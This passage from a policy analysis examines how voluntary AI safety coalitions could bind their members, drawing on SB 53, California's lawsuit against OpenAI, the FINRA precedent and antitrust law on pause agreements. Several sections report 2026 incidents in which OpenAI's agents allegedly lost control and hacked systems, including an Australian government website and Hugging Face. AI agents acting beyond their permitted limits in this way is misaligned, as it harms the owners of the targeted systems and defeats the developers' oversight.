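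Under SB 53, companies write their own plans and can revise them if they publish the new version with a justification. A developer can therefore lower its standards openly, but it can't legally ignore a policy it has published. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. If a breach is worth $100 million to a developer, the state would have to prove at least 100 violations to make it unprofitable, even if punishment were certain, and at least 250 if the chance of punishment were 40%.

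When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it cited its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law on the front page of the complaint, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. Of these cases, this one comes closest to punishing an AI developer for breaking voluntary promises. The nuisance claim depends on the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created for the public, not on any promise, so a developer couldn't avoid such a claim by leaving a coalition or never joining one.

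California wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, it is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of the 80 incidents in which OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, the two named OpenAI companies would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. Giving up profits could also be a serious penalty, since it would remove the gain that made a breach worthwhile. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

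The lawsuit could also help with detection. The attorney general's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, said the required exchange of evidence between the two sides could produce a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). If the parties settle before trial, much of that evidence may stay private.

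Some states are making audits compulsory, and Illinois will require them from 2028. Developers covered by such a law couldn't avoid the expense of an audit by leaving a coalition. The coalition could also ask for something the law doesn't require, such as the right to assign the auditors itself.

### Why FINRA can punish its members

FINRA, the model for the planned AI standards body, can punish stockbrokers because the Securities Exchange Act bars most of them from dealing with the public unless they belong to a registered association, which for nearly all of them means FINRA. It can demand records and testimony, and ban people from the industry if they refuse. A panel hears disciplinary cases, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members. A broker who loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it, and finally to a federal court.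 An expelled broker loses most of its business, whereas a developer expelled from a voluntary AI coalition could go on selling its models.

Until 1983, brokers could choose not to join FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. But a 1938 law let the association stop its members from giving outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which made membership valuable. This is a useful precedent for a voluntary AI coalition because it shows that members can put outsiders at a substantial disadvantage. However, Congress had explicitly permitted this, and AI developers that agreed to treat outsiders worse without such permission would risk an antitrust case.

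In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar change from voluntary to compulsory membership for AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models to a standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part to release models in the United States. During the voluntary period, a developer that disliked a finding could leave and release its model anyway. Once participation was compulsory, a developer that left would lose access to the American market, a much larger loss than forfeiting any deposit discussed here.

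Compulsory membership doesn't guarantee that an industry-run body will be strict. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes continuing concern that public members can acquire their own conflicts of interest. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that financial self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Public overseers of an AI standards body would need the power to overrule it when it was too lenient with its largest members.

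## How AI coalitions differ from other voluntary groups

Most of the evidence on strict membership terms comes from groups that were larger than an AI coalition would be, or whose members didn't compete for the same customers. Antitrust law also limits what rival companies may promise one another, a constraint that communes didn't face.

### Few members

AI coalitions have far fewer members than some voluntary groups in other industries, so losing one member matters more. Responsible Care had 191 members in 2000, and the banks' climate alliance had nearly 150 at its peak. Six companies signed the White House Accord, three are planning a standards authority, and the proposed testing contract had two parties. Losing one bank out of 150 would shrink the climate alliance by less than 1 per cent, but the testing coalition would end if either party left.

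A threat to leave carries unusual weight in an AI coalition. In the six-developer example where a safety measure costs 7, the stable coalition has three members who gain 2 each, and all of them gain nothing if one leaves. Any member can therefore press for softer terms by threatening to leave, although it would also lose 2 by leaving. A small coalition may end up with whatever terms its most reluctant member will accept.

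A developer that leaves a group of three may end the whole effort, so it has a good reason to stay if it values that effort. A bank could leave its alliance and expect the other members to carry on. The theory of stable coalitions, in which each member's departure matters, therefore fits AI developers better than it fits 150 banks.

Expulsion seemed to keep polluters out of some industry programmes, but it is harder to justify in a coalition with few members. A chemical association can expel one minor company without losing much. An AI coalition that expelled Google or OpenAI would lose a large share of the models it was set up to check, and both companies know that. Demanding terms can still work in a small group, but they need penalties that let the member stay, such as forfeiting a deposit.

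### Rivals for the same customers and staff

AI developers compete for people as well as customers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a report that Meta hired one specialist away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. According to a lawsuit described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the leading laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, 2026).

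AI developers face more competitive pressure to break their commitments than nuclear utilities or members of religious communes did. When the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, most of them sold electricity in regions where customers had no other supplier, so they didn't lose customers when they shut a plant for repairs. Members of a commune gain when the others work harder, whereas an AI developer may lose business when a rival improves. Both groups are therefore poor guides to how AI coalitions will handle rules that slow their members down. A better guide is probably the race model, in which a careful team gets nothing if a hastier one finishes first.

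Coalition members should find a fixed waiting period easier to accept than a rule that holds back a model until its developer fixes a fault. If every member waits 30 days before each release, they all reach the market a month later but in the same order. An open-ended delay affects one company at a time, and its rivals can use that time to take its customers. However, an open-ended delay does more for safety when a test finds a serious problem. Neither kind of delay protects members from competition by developers outside the coalition.

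### Benefits that outsiders share

Most of what a safety coalition produces is useful to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their 2025 tests, so any other developer could learn from them for free. The lesson of the strict sects therefore applies less well to AI coalitions, because the sects could shut out people who didn't follow the rules.

However, a coalition doesn't have to keep all the benefits of its work to itself. In the earlier example of four members with 10 units of effort each, a member gets 20 by staying. If it leaves, it gets 10 from its own projects and up to 15 from the others' work, depending on how much reaches outsiders. It does at least as well by staying if the coalition withholds at least a third of that 15 from members that leave.

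Protection against copying is one benefit members could keep to themselves. In April 2026, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from replicating their technology. Members can share a list of suspicious accounts without publishing it, and the list is most valuable while it's current. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give developers a narrow antitrust exemption to exchange such information, as well as information about cyber and biological threats and loss of control over AI.

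Members could also keep shared testing tools and customer certificates for themselves, but not urgent safety warnings. The benefits easiest to reserve for members may therefore be those least related to safety. Without some members-only benefits, demanding terms give members a reason to leave and nothing to lose by leaving, so lighter terms would do more to keep them in.

### Trade secrets and changing models

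The nuclear institute borrows some of its inspectors from other utilities. An AI coalition could hardly do the same, because an engineer from a rival laboratory who checked a model's safety might also learn how to build a better one. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, lists trade secrets among the legal risks for developers that coordinate on safety. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, which sells no competing product.

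This weakens the case for peer inspection but not for inspection in general, because an independent evaluator has less use for a trade secret than a rival has. Inspection then depends on a few organisations that developers trust, and an evaluator working inside two competing laboratories must keep each one's secrets from the other.

AI models also change much faster than power stations. If a developer released a new version every two months and inspectors visited every two years, as they did at nuclear plants, the inspectors would examine one version in 12. A certificate under ISO 14001 can remain informative for a while because a factory's management system changes slowly, but a certificate for an AI model may soon describe a product that nobody uses. Developers prefer occasional outside tests because they want to protect their secrets, but those tests are less useful when models change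 quickly. For its checks to be informative, a coalition needs continuing access, which is more demanding.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But some kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the justification. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way.

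The table applies these standards to what an AI coalition might ask of its members. It draws on Felstead's two articles and on Holland & Knight's 2026 analysis of *pacing agreements*, in which developers promise to slow down until safety research catches up. The entries are informed predictions rather than court rulings.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Low | A 1993 law protects joint research and testing |
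| Common technical standards | Low to moderate | The rule of reason applies to standards bodies, but standards can shut out competitors |
| Sharing warnings about threats | Low | Agencies accepted similar sharing in cybersecurity |
| Embedded evaluators | Low | Each company can admit them without coordinating with rivals |
| One developer pausing alone | Low | There is no agreement |
| A shared auditor that tells all developers to pause when one model fails | Uncertain | One company's failure restricts another's output |
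| A contract between rivals to pause | High | A court may treat it as an agreement to limit output |
| A pause that the law requires | None | Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The 1993 law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research and testing. Partners that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. If a testing arrangement unlawfully cost customers $50 million, these partners would owe $50 million rather than $150 million. Felstead notes that this protection applies to companies making or carrying out a contract, so a formal agreement to test each other's models, though a more demanding commitment, is legally safer than an informal one.

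The Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of members' products, so a pause could be challenged under antitrust law, and a safety motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't their customers, but testing this would take a company years of litigation.

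Felstead's most important point is that the features that would make a pause hold also prove that an agreement exists. Members need to commit themselves, notify one another, verify that the others have stopped, and penalise those that haven't. Much the same features sustain cooperation in the race model. Theory therefore supports promising to slow down if rivals do, but that promise is one of the riskiest a developer can make under antitrust law.

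In its charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Felstead reasons that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

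Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second promise much more favorably, but that promise would do less to stop a member from racing ahead.

Developers have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that such a rule would help the leading AI laboratories because there are so few of them. If four laboratories in an industry of six worked together, only two others would remain.

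### What officials and companies said in 2026

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies were working on new guidelines in July. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, had asked them to presume that AI joint ventures limited to research, testing and similar work are good for competition. That presumption would give many testing arrangements more legal protection, but it would not protect a pause.

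The debate became more urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. He suggested checkpoints where a model with a dangerous ability would have to pass safety tests before its developer went further, and possibly limits on computing power. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support, and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

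Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, an Argentine news report, reports that he said nobody had asked for a meeting. Woodward was considering updating a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, thought legitimate safety cooperation needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

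The companies disagreed about what legal permission they needed to cooperate. OpenAI said it could work with Anthropic and Google without a waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would permit much more than Amodei's waiver for conversations. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI meant joint testing and warnings, while the companies that sought the exemption wanted to agree on pace. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's commentary, Miller also finds more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the argument over a waiver.

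Private lawsuits are harder to prevent than government ones. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on behalf of others like them. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they also contend that antitrust law does not allow rival companies to agree that competing has become too dangerous.

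The subscribers' evidence looks weak. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on Amodei's essay and on rivals' public endorsements of it. Courts have held that companies don't break Section 1 merely by following one another's behaviour, so the subscribers will need to show that the executives reached an agreement. A signed coalition agreement with deadlines and penalties would make that much easier to show.

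In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether developers need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One suggested that the DOJ could review a proposed arrangement in advance and say whether it intended to challenge it. A favorable answer would reassure a coalition that tests models, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Until the law changes, a coalition can safely require extensive testing and disclosure from its members, but it has to let each of them decide how fast to develop AI.

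### When one developer has an accident

The 2026 incidents suggest that AI developers share a reputation, as nuclear utilities do, though less completely. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that public fear grew after OpenAI's agents carried out several hacks, including one on an Australian government website. A Quinnipiac University poll found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI. The response reached beyond OpenAI. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the whole industry to slow down, and five other companies signed the White House Accord alongside OpenAI.

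But California sued only OpenAI, and the poll asked about candidates, not what had changed voters' minds. Former employees of AI companies had also been issuing warnings. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, so the public may have been reacting to several developers' failures rather than blaming all of them for one.

Customers can also switch between AI developers more easily than households could change their electricity supplier. Suppose an accident drives away 100 of a developer's customers, and 80 move to rivals while 20 stop using AI. The rivals gain overall if they lose fewer than 80 of their own customers because of the accident. If they expect to gain, they have less reason to help a careless competitor improve. A disaster that led governments to restrict all advanced models would hurt every developer, so the nuclear comparison is strongest for the worst accidents.

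Shared reputation strengthens the case for strict terms on catastrophic risks, where members have a common interest in inspecting one another. For ordinary faults, a developer may prefer to let its rivals' reputations suffer.

### Developers and governments outside the coalition

An AI coalition is unlikely to cover every important developer, whereas every American nuclear operator belongs to its industry's institute. Amodei's plan starts with companies in democratic countries and leaves worldwide cooperation for later. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Companies that release models for anyone to download, and so can't recall them, may also stay out.

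These outsiders matter more when members agree to slow down than when they agree to test their models. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. In the theory of stable coalitions, outsiders only benefit from members' efforts, but in a race they can also overtake the members. Finding a fault in a member's model through testing, by contrast, makes that model safer whatever outsiders do. Outsiders are therefore a reason for lenient terms on pace, but not necessarily on inspection.

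Governments may also want AI development to move quickly. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe "a hoax" in September 2026, two weeks before he signed the Accord. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The Accord softened this position, but its sponsor still wants the United States to stay ahead. A coalition therefore can't count on the kind of official support that helped the nuclear institute keep its members.

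Some official pressure reaches companies that stay out. In December, the DOJ issued a memo on companies' use of AI that cited the Accord and called for rigorous internal controls, although the department said it wouldn't act as a "general regulator", according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. Prosecutors might therefore expect similar controls from a company that never signed. State laws further narrow the gap between members' and outsiders' obligations. New York's safety law takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's, doesn't depend on whether a developer has joined a coalition, according to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer. A member gains less by leaving if outsiders have to meet similar requirements anyway.

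### Whether demanding terms entrench the leaders

Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. One member of the Chamber of Commerce's panel, which included people from across the political spectrum, pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition.

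Strict terms can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. A $20 million audit costs about 0.03 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $70 billion a year, but 20 per cent for a start-up that brings in $100 million. If hospitals and banks bought only certified models, the start-up would have to pay for the audit or lose those customers. The leading companies could also write the tests to suit their own models or choose the auditors who know their systems best. An agreement to slow down might favour them even more by protecting their positions, especially if it also bound the companies trailing them.

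Felstead replies that safety cooperation needs only a narrow legal mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. He rejects a general exemption for AI laboratories. A coalition can also scale its duties to the danger a model poses, so that a small company with a modest model doesn't face the same audit as OpenAI. If only the leaders slow down, their smaller competitors have a chance to catch up, which would weaken the leaders' position rather than entrench it.

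These replies are convincing for testing but less so for membership benefits. To keep its members, a coalition needs to offer something they would lose by leaving, such as access to important customers. But the more valuable the benefit, the more it harms competitors that can't join. A coalition can reduce this conflict by admitting any developer that meets published standards, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and letting an outside body decide who qualifies. Small or new companies could then get the benefit as long as they accepted the terms.
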